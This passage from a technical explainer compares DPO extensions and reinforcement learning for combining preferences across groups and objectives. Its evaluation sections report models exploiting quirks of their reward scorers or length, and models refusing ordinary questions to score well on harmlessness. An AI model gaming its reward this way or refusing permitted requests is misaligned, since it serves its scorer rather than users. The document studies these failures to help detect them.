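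They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Reward model and labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Grid of scores, combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
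| Grid of scores, combined, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when each response was scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that some of the labels strongly oppose. A developer could use these cautious scores as targets for regression on reward gaps, but Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train a language model on them.

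### Linking labels from the same person

Asking the same person to judge a pair twice can distinguish the two populations, which anonymous labels cannot do. If everyone is lukewarm about A, raters repeat their choice 51% of the time. In the population with a mild majority and a firm minority, they repeat it 70% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to correct DPO. They train an extra model to predict two labels from one person and use it to estimate V, the variance of the reward gap across people. They then replace the usual preference probability σ(z) in the DPO loss with

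σ(z) + (α/2) · σ″(z) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The theory sets α to 1, and α = 0 gives plain DPO.

The correction comes from a Taylor expansion, which is accurate only when people's reward gaps are close together. On the example pair, the correction makes the result worse. Training an initially indifferent model with α = 1 gives A a lead of +0.35, compared with +0.21 without the correction and −0.25 at the average-reward optimum. An α of about 4.8 would give the right answer, but finding that value requires already knowing the answer. In a synthetic test with three groups, α = 1 was enough for the model to favour the responses with the highest average reward, and larger values worked better.

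An exact method exists, but it needs much more data. Each pair goes to a panel with one rater from each of several equally large groups. The developer keeps only the pairs on which the panel is unanimous and runs DPO with z multiplied by the number of groups. For the example pair, the panel has three raters from the majority and one from the minority. All four choose A 0.7% of the time and B 1.9% of the time. A therefore wins 27% of the unanimous panels, which is σ(−1), and solving 4z = −1 gives the average-reward optimum, z = −0.25.

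The method works because multiplying Bradley-Terry probabilities adds the reward gaps. However, the loss ignores panels that disagree, which make up 97% of these panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types of user, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and a loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models. The average slope of such a loss must be zero at the correct z for every possible combination of group preferences, which is possible only if panels that disagree contribute no slope.

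The unanimous-panel loss was tested by training Llama-3-8B on dialogue data relabelled by three simulated groups. One group preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. The table gives the share of test pairs on which each model agreed with the groups' average reward.

| Training data | DPO model | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | 67.4% | 89.6% |
| Unanimous panels | 71.7% | 93.9% |

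The researchers redrew each panel's simulated labels until everyone agreed. Redrawing simulated labels is free, but a developer would have to pay for every panel, including those that disagreed. The reward model trained on anonymous labels also beat the DPO model trained on unanimous panels by 18 points. In this experiment, having an explicit reward model mattered much more than knowing about the groups, although preferences based on length are unusually easy for a reward model to learn.

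For practical use, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label, but it needs enough data from each group and requires the explicit reward models that DPO avoids. A developer who has these models could also run regression on the averaged reward gaps, which keeps the size of each gap.

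### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, aim for the lowest possible loss on whichever group has the highest loss. (They call their method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) It requires a group label on every pair. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a pair from the pooled data and compute its DPO loss.
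2. Raise the weight of the pair's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the pair, with the step multiplied by the group's weight.

Steps 2 and 3 also correct for the size of each group's dataset. If the loss is convex, as when developers train only a language model's last layer, the worst group's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training iterations.

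The method adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. The two groups in the example pair then don't conflict, because the model can learn a lead of +1 for the majority and −4 for the minority. The changing weights mainly help groups with little data or hard-to-learn preferences.

If the prompt doesn't include the name, the groups have to share one answer. On the example pair, group-robust DPO then leaves the model indifferent between A and B, as MGDA-Decoupled does, because the two groups' losses are equal at that point and any move towards A or B raises one of them. The result would be the same for any two groups that favour opposite responses, whatever their sizes or the strength of their preferences.

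A group can also have a high loss even when the model serves it well. If a group's labels split 73 to 27, its loss can't fall below 0.58, whereas the minimum for a 98 to 2 split is 0.09. The algorithm may therefore keep adding weight to a group whose members are merely undecided.

Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss instead of DPO's. Across five runs, adding group weights to this loss reduced the worst-served country's loss, raised its accuracy, and narrowed the gaps between countries. The preferred response was always a country's most popular answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how the method treats minorities within a country. The researchers acknowledge that the weighting offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

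### Finding groups that nobody labelled

If the developer has identity numbers but no group labels, expectation-maximisation (EM) can look for groups in the choices themselves. EM is a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and fitting a model to each group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, adapt it to DPO:

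1. Choose the number of types and make one copy of the starting model for each.
2. For each rater, calculate how well each model predicts all of that rater's choices, and convert the results into probabilities of belonging to each type.
3. Set each type's share of the population to the average of these probabilities.
4. Train each model with DPO, weighting every label by the probability that its rater belongs to that model's type.
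5. Repeat from step 2.

The algorithm as printed starts with identical models and equal shares, so every rater would belong equally to every type and all the models would receive the same training. An implementation has to add some initial difference, such as random group assignments.

Several labels from the same rater make it much easier to tell which group the rater belongs to. Suppose the models have already learned the preferences in the example pair. A rater who chooses B once still has a 45% chance of belonging to the majority, but a rater who chooses B on five such pairs has a chance of about 0.5%.

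Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if rewards are linear in known features, one comparison per rater can't identify the rater types, even with unlimited raters. One choice per rater is enough if each rater picks the best of three responses. Choosing A from A, B and C shows that the same person prefers A to both B and C, which links two comparisons much as a rater ID would. Real rewards may not be linear in known features, so the result is a reason to try three-way choices but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

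Shirali and colleagues criticise the EM approach for its complexity and lack of guarantees. A successor, *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), partly addresses this by proving that its version of EM converges to a stationary point under assumptions such as smoothness, but that point need not correspond to the real groups.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Reinforcement learning can also combine several groups' preferences into one model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses EM to fit several reward models, then maximises the average reward of the group whose average is lowest. It also proves a lower bound on how far RLHF with a single reward model falls short for a group. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In the paper's film-review experiment, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. Training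 on a single reward model made the reviews positive but did not make them concise. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min rule generalises the weighted sum, with the weights set to the least favourable combination.

Max-min depends on the level of each group's rewards, but comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's rewards. Suppose response A scores 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, while B scores 0 and 4. With beta = 1, the majority is worst off and the max-min optimum gives A a probability of 73%. Adding 3 to both of the majority's scores changes no comparison, but it lowers A's probability at the optimum to 20%. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a rule applied to the groups' rewards for each response is unaffected by such shifts only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. A developer using max-min therefore has to set a meaningful zero for each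 group, as Safe RLHF did for harm with its safety labels.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by sharing a model instead of having its own. The unknown constant cancels because regret is a difference between two rewards. Their procedure trains a single model with weighted DPO, estimates each group's regret from the models that EM produced, and raises the weights of the groups with the most regret. On the example pair, the optimal model gives A a probability of 16%, which leaves both groups with a regret of 0.57.

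### Choosing whose preferences count

The rules give very different results on the same preferences.

| Rule | A's share |
|---|---|
| Pooled anonymous labels, DPO or RLHF | 55% |
| Highest average reward | 44% |
| Lowest worst-group loss, no group in the prompt | 50% |
| Highest worst-group reward | 73% or 20%, depending on the zero |
| Lowest worst-group regret | 16% |
| Separate models | 73% for the majority, 2% for the minority |

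No experiment can decide which of these is correct, because they rest on different views of what people owe one another. The argument for the average is that it counts everyone equally and gives strong preferences more weight. Splitting one group into two also leaves the average unchanged, but can change which group is worst off. However, Bradley-Terry measures the strength of a preference by how consistently people choose, so someone who is certain about a trivial matter looks the same as someone with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

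Protecting the worst-off group makes more sense when a minority could suffer serious harm and is too small to influence an average. But it can also let a tiny group with unusual tastes determine the result for everyone. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and they offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

For matters of taste, such as the length of a summary, separate models for each group avoid an unnecessary compromise. A weight-conditioned model can do the same without the extra copies. Both approaches require information about the current user's preferences, and neither determines what the model should do when one user's request affects other people. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

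All these options except pooling need information that links labels to people or groups. Developers usually can't recover this information later, so they should store at least an ID for each rater, even if they haven't yet decided how to combine the preferences.

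## Checking whether the combination worked

A DPO extension can train smoothly and still produce the wrong trade-off. The loss can fall and the model can rank held-out pairs well, even though it ignores one objective or writes responses unlike any that raters compared. A few tests that take fairly little effort catch most of these failures. The first comes before training, because a developer who combines scores needs to know how much each one varies.

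### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Suppose a helpfulness model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, a safety classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer weights both at 0.5. If the scores are uncorrelated, helpfulness accounts for 99% of the variance in the weighted sum, so safety has almost no influence despite its equal weight.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this. For example, response C might score 6 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while response D scores 5 and 0.9.

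| | Helpfulness gap | Safety gap | Weighted total, C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | +1 | −0.4 | +0.30 |
| Scores divided by their standard deviations | +0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |

C wins on the raw scores, although its lead in helpfulness is ordinary and its deficit in safety is unusually large. D wins after scaling, and raw scores with weights of 0.09 and 0.91 would give the same ranking. Subtracting the mean does not affect a margin or regression on reward gaps, because the mean cancels. But scaling changes the size of the total, so the developer has to retune beta.

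Work on reinforcement learning shows that a small imbalance between rewards can let one dominate training. In *AeSlides* (2026), which trains a model to lay out slides, one of four rewards dominated when its standard deviation was about three times the others'. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes two rewards on different scales, one of which contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other.

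The usual remedy in that field, standardising each reward separately as *GDPO* does, doesn't work for DPO pairs. With only two responses, standardising makes every gap the same size, so the gaps of 1 and 4 in the example pair become equal and A wins, as it does in a weighted vote of labels. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) has a version that suits offline training better. It samples from the starting model once, measures each reward's mean and standard deviation, and keeps those constants throughout. For DPO, the developer should measure the spread of the gaps between responses to the same prompt, because a safety score can vary a lot between prompts but hardly at all between two answers to the same prompt.

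The weights are applied after each reward is divided by its standard deviation. Multiplying a reward by 0.25 before that step also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.25, so the division cancels the weight. *RVPO* (2026) points out this problem for yes-or-no criteria.

Dividing each reward by its spread isn't always right. Reward models fitted to preference labels already share the Bradley-Terry scale, so if harmlessness gaps are larger because raters agree more, dividing discards that information. It is also risky when a score is almost constant, because it amplifies noise.

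*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Raising a reward from 4 below r₀ to 2 below it then adds 1.89, while raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. An excellent score on one objective can therefore no longer make up for a terrible one on another. This objective differs from the weighted sum, so a developer should choose it for that behaviour, not just to rescale the rewards.

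Putting scores on a common scale doesn't stop a model from exploiting a flaw in one scorer. For image generators, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises the scores, then applies prompt-dependent gates and a veto against such exploits.

### The tests in order

1. Train one model on each objective alone. These endpoints show how far each score can move.
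2. Train at least five weightings and save checkpoints along the way. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs every tenth of an epoch.
3. Have every model answer held-out prompts, and score each objective separately with judges that played no part in training.
4. Plot the scores together with those of the untrained model, and plot each score against the distance from the reference model.
5. Add the results of loss weighting and of best-of-n sampling to the same plots.
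6. Read the endpoints' answers to the same prompts side by side.

Independent judges matter because a model can learn the quirks of the scorer used to train it. UPO's safety results and MODPO's question-answering results are partly circular for this reason. Zhou and colleagues left best-of-n out of their main question-answering comparison because it picks responses by the evaluation score, which gives it an unfair advantage. The same objection applies less strongly to MODPO and RLHF, which were trained on those scores.

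Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined score. It involves no training of the language model, so it shows what the scorers can achieve by themselves. Its distance from the starting model is about

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.2 for n = 64 and 3.9 for n = 128. Zhou and colleagues used this formula to choose an n that matched MODPO's distance. That gave 64 at a beta of 0.5, but an impractically large number at 0.1, so they settled for 128. If best-of-n wins at an equal distance, training has failed to use information that the scorers contain. A developer who has only preference labels can score the samples with the weighted implicit rewards of the two endpoints.

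Detecting small differences also requires repeated training runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 DPO variants on school mathematics, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds for each variant. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. The best variants listed gained about 4 points, which would be significant in a single comparison (p = 0.013 and 0.019) but misses the threshold of 0.0026 for 19 comparisons. ODPO scored 1.4 points below DPO, well within the variation between seeds. With only five seeds, the results don't establish that the gains are real or that the variants are equal.

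### What each measure leaves out

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. One front dominates another if every model on the second is dominated by some model on the first. That is a strong result, but real fronts often cross. Plots can also make fronts look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues showed only the checkpoints that lay on a front. They did this for every method, but picking the best of many noisy scores still overstates quality. It is safer to choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report scores on another.

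Hypervolume, which reduces a front to a single number, is an area when there are two objectives. Say three models score (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference point is (0, 0). Each model covers a rectangle, and the rectangles overlap. Hypervolume counts the overlap once, as the definition in *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes explicit, so the area is

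0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48

The next table repeats the calculation for other sets of models and other reference points.

| Models on the front | Reference (−1, −1) | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.18 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The two extremes | 3.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| The balanced model | 2.56 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The two extremes can score higher than, the same as, or lower than the balanced model, depending on the reference point. *APEX* (2026) warns about this dependence and uses different reference points for different purposes. A hypervolume therefore means little without its reference point and the untrained model's hypervolume. Comparison with the untrained model showed that COS-DPO's gain on Alpaca-7B was tiny.

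Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which model. *PARM* (2025) adds the mean inner product, which multiplies each model's scores by its requested weights, sums the results, and averages these sums over the models. With weights of 0.8/0.2, 0.5/0.5 and 0.2/0.8, the three models have a mean inner product of 0.69. If the two extreme models swapped places, the hypervolume would stay at 0.48 but the mean inner product would fall to 0.45. *Panacea* (2024) uses both measures and adds sparsity and spacing, which describe how evenly the models cover the front.

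If a judge weighs helpfulness and harmlessness together, as in RACO's safety test, the win rate depends on how the judge trades one off against the other. Asking the judge about each objective separately avoids this. Researchers also often use too few prompts to measure win rates reliably. It takes about 600 prompts to distinguish a lead of 54% to 46% from chance.

Developers estimate the KL distance by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). This difference is summed over tokens, so the distance can grow just because the model writes longer responses. A shift of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens and 8 over 400. The distance also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

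The validation margin, which Chen and colleagues used for RACO's summaries, is the winner's average share of the two responses' combined probability on held-out pairs. It takes less compute because it needs no new responses, but it covers only the responses in those pairs, not what the model itself writes. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a probability of 1%. If the winner falls to 0.1% and the loser to 0.001%, the margin rises from 0.50 to 0.99, even though the model is now a tenth as likely to write the better response.

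Real training runs behave similarly. In a vision-language experiment in *ACPO* (2026), DPO reached a gap of about 27 between the implicit rewards of the preferred response (+2) and the rejected one (−25). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found little or no correlation between how well a DPO model ranks pairs and how often its own responses win.

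### When both responses become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this problem, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. In one test they trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. DPO moves the model along the difference between the two words' internal vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other removes the large part of their meaning that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder can point towards words with the opposite meaning.

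Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with the sole goal of refusing unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses, and both models refused less often afterwards. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly compared one refusal with another.

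If two equally weighted objectives disagree on a pair, the weighted loss is lowest when the two responses are equally likely. Rafailov and Chittepu's group point out that each response can then have half the probability, or both can have almost none.

To detect displacement, a developer should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, on both training and held-out pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both fall on test data too. A fall doesn't prove damage. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so almost any later change makes those responses less likely, and in Rafailov and Chittepu's experiments win rates rose at first as these probabilities fell. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which responses became more likely instead, and the developer can find that out only by sampling from the model.

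Razin and colleagues' preferred remedy is to remove pairs whose responses look alike to the model. For each response, they add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token, giving h₊ for the preferred response and h₋ for the rejected one. They then compute

h₊ · h₋ − ‖h₊‖²

A high value predicts displacement, but the number of edits between the two texts does not. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest values, after correcting for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. This filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, and an objective such as brevity may depend on pairs with nearly the same content. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses keeps all the data and also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less.

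Newer work has tested that term and changed the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that imitation largely stops the decline in the probability of preferred responses, but that the model still gets worse at tasks outside the training target. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct. The test set should therefore include tasks that none of the objectives covers.

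Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible responses or only those in the dataset. With the narrower penalty, each response in the dataset has at most 37% of its original probability at the optimum, provided some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Their SquaredPO loss divides beta by the ratio π/π_ref for each response, so if a response's probability halves, its beta doubles. On summarisation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results. Using this loss in a multi-objective method loses the exact match with KL-penalised RLHF, because the penalty is not the KL divergence.

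### Training past the best point

Optimising a language model too far against an explicit reward model raises its reward score while its real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human judgment and training another on its labels. DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and Chittepu's group trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries at seven values of beta, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the best checkpoint often came after only 25% of the first pass through the data.

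The curve fitted the formula

win rate = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance

and a and b are constants. Its peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a developer can estimate the best distance from a handful of checkpoints. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact form deserves little trust. The remedies are a higher beta, an early stop chosen by an independent judge, or a loss such as IPO's, which aims for a fixed lead instead of an ever larger one. The best moment may differ between weightings, and comparing methods only at the end of training can reward the one that learns most slowly.

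Models often over-optimise for length, because raters often prefer longer answers and length is easy to learn. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length alone predicted more of the implicit reward for small models and for models held close to the reference model. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but didn't prevent the later decline in win rate. Developers should therefore report average length beside every score and use a win rate that corrects for length. If short answers matter in their own right, brevity can be one of the objectives.

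### Refusals and weights that do nothing

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect harmlessness score. The prompts in MODPO's safety test were all attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the test couldn't show whether a model had also begun to refuse ordinary questions. A better test set should also include harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous, so that refusals on them can be counted separately. If those refusals rise with the weight on harmlessness, the training data needs more ordinary prompts where the preferred answer is helpful.

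Sometimes changing the weights has no visible effect, as when Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO. The intermediate weightings then cluster around one point on a plot. If the two endpoints are there too, the model hasn't learned the objectives separately, and the developer should check the labels, the learning rate or the number of trainable parameters. If the endpoints are far apart, the problem is the method of combining them.

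When scores exist for every response, the developer can compute the winner of each pair with one objective weighted at 0.2 and again at 0.8, then count how many winners change. This takes minutes and needs no training. If only 3% change, the objectives mostly agree or one reward outweighs the other, and a different DPO extension won't help much.

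## DPO extensions compared with reinforcement learning on explicit rewards

Several DPO extensions have the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF. MODPO reaches it by adding a margin to the DPO loss, SACPO by training in two rounds, and regression on reward gaps by targeting it directly. But the proofs assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution over responses. Neither assumption holds in practice, so two methods with the same optimum can still produce different models.

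A gap between DPO extensions and reinforcement learning could have several causes. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model has just generated, while most DPO extensions use a fixed set. An explicit reward model may also score unfamiliar responses more accurately than an implicit reward does. And when a network is too small to represent the optimal policy, DPO and RLHF arrive at different approximations of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a single reward, so applying it to several rewards requires some inference.

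### Fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models with the same loss on the same preferences and varied only where the responses came from:

1. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, standing in for human raters, relabelled four public datasets.
2. In the offline version, a language model with 770 million parameters trained directly on these labels.
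3. In the online version, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same labels. It then chose between pairs of responses that the language model wrote during training.

Both versions used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO's. The online version had no extra information about the raters' preferences, because its preference model was trained only on the offline labels.

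At the same distance from the starting model, online training generally produced higher win rates than offline training. Its best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The experiments covered many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline version is unlikely to explain the gap. PPO can't explain the gap either, because neither version used it. A developer can therefore get this benefit with a DPO-style loss and fresh samples, as MO-ODPO does for several objectives.

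To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs and trained new models on those pairs in random order. Using the original order would have repeated the online run. The shuffled pairs were little better than the original dataset, except on a set of chatbot conversations. Since the pairs were identical, the benefit of online training came from seeing each pair at about the time the model might have written it. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a developer could generate new responses in batches instead of at every step.

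Offline training barely improved on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the finished online model, even though those responses were better. It did better when at least one response came from the starting model. A likely reason is that training on two responses the model would almost never write can change their relative probability without changing what the model does write.

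This affects every method that scores responses before training, including MODPO and regression. Sampling responses from the developer's own starting model seems safer than downloading a dataset that a stronger model wrote. Using a larger model is not a substitute, because the gap narrowed only slowly as models grew to 11 billion parameters.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with ordinary DPO, which used a fixed dataset, and iterative DPO, which repeatedly sampled responses from the latest model, labelled them with a reward model and trained again. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to ordinary DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Against iterative DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%, so fresh samples closed part of the gap.

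Their safety experiment is more relevant here because it combined separate labels for helpfulness and safety, both from the Safe RLHF data. Xu and colleagues merged the labels by preferring the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is relative to the model released with Safe RLHF, and a lower harm score is better.

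| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after imitating safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs where both are unsafe | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
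| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after imitating safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

PPO is clearly ahead, but the paper's main comparison overstates its lead. The DPO model in that comparison was trained without pairs where both responses are safe. Under the merging rule, those are the only pairs whose winner depends on helpfulness, so the model had no helpfulness labels to learn from. The DPO model trained with those pairs scored 2.46 on helpfulness, higher than PPO without the extra imitation stage. It was still much less safe, and PPO with the same imitation stage beat it on both measures.

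Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its helpfulness hardly changed over four rounds. One possible reason is that when safety decides a comparison, even a large difference in helpfulness doesn't affect the label, whereas PPO receives the full score.

The gap was wider on programming problems, where the reward was 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With a 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 44.4% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark, compared with 38.6% for the model trained only by imitation and 34.2% for iterative DPO. On harder problems from CodeContests, where each method could submit 10 programs out of 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4%, imitation 15.2% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code, which fits the likelihood displacement described in the previous section.

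PPO needed careful tuning and did not always beat imitation. With a batch size of 64 and none of the improvements that Xu and colleagues recommend, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the rate of imitation. It solved 44.4% after they normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the trained one. A comparison with badly tuned PPO can therefore make any DPO extension look good. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the improved PPO (29.4%) did not beat imitation (30.0%).

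### How implicit rewards judge unfamiliar text

An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same language model and train on the same labels with the same loss. The explicit model computes a score by applying one linear layer to the network's hidden vector for the whole prompt and response. The implicit reward instead depends directly on the probability of each token in the response.

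*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which implicit rewards ranked new responses less accurately than explicit ones. The researchers trained both types on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds each. Explicit reward models did better on paraphrased or translated test responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differ in subject from the training data.

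Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. Suppose a training pair ranks "I can't help with that" above a dangerous answer. Training an explicit reward model on this pair tends to raise the scores of other responses with similar hidden vectors, such as "Sorry, I won't do this". Training an implicit one raises the probability of the first refusal's tokens, and the reward for the second refusal may stay the same or fall.

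This weakness matters for MODPO when its margin comes from an implicit reward, as in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments. If the responses in the helpfulness dataset cover familiar topics in a different style, an explicit harmlessness model would probably give more accurate margins. The choice between an explicit and an implicit reward may matter less if the responses differ mainly in topic.

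Poor ranking doesn't fully explain why offline models write worse responses than online ones. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, separate preference models ranked pairs of responses more accurately than language models of the same size. But offline language models that ranked more accurately did not reliably write better responses, and the online models, which wrote the best responses, ranked the dataset's pairs slightly worse than chance. An accurate reward model seems to help mainly by labelling the new responses that the language model trains on.

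Razin and colleagues found evidence against another common explanation, which is that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. An implicit reward model with 1 billion parameters could not write a single valid route, yet it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model.

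An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). When δ and β are both 1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, the trained model may then produce fewer than three per million and still rank every pair correctly.

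### When the network cannot represent the optimum

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method performs better when one of the networks is too limited. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so any performance gap comes from the networks. They score each model by its average true reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

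| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best language model | DPO and RLHF are equal |
| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good |
| The best language model only | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither, with the same limits on both | Offline DPO and RLHF are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Either can win |

RLHF has the advantage in the second row because it directly optimizes the trade-off between reward and penalty across the available language models. DPO optimizes how well the model predicts the labels, and a limited network may do this by fitting comparisons that have little effect on the average reward. In the third row, RLHF optimizes against a faulty reward model, whereas DPO doesn't use a reward model.

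Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, an old 774-million-parameter model. They used a public harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the language model was limited, and lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model.

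They interpret earlier experiments similarly. DPO beat PPO in one of the original DPO tests, where the reward model was small and had little training. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues on the Tülu 2 models, RLHF with a good reward model could beat DPO. These comparisons also varied other factors, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled tests.

Fresh samples don't remove the problem in the second row. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF even with a sampling method designed to imitate RLHF's objective, and this method becomes less accurate as reward differences grow. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage over online DPO increased with the scale. Online DPO may therefore be a poor fit for a safety objective with overwhelming preferences, because those preferences correspond to large reward gaps.

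A developer with several objectives could have a good reward model for one and a poor one for another. With MODPO, a natural choice is to use the labels for the objective with the least reliable reward model, as long as those labels aren't almost all one-sided.

### Correcting DPO for a limited network

In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, described at the start, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ. Increasing θ raises the log-odds of the first response against the third and lowers the log-odds of the second against the third by the same amount. With a large beta, RLHF's optimum is at βθ = −0.5, which favours the second response.

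DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears:

| Comparisons in the data | DPO's value of βθ |
|---|---|
| Only the first response against the second | −0.50 |
| Equal numbers of all three pairs | −0.43 |
| Almost all the first response against the third | +1.00 |

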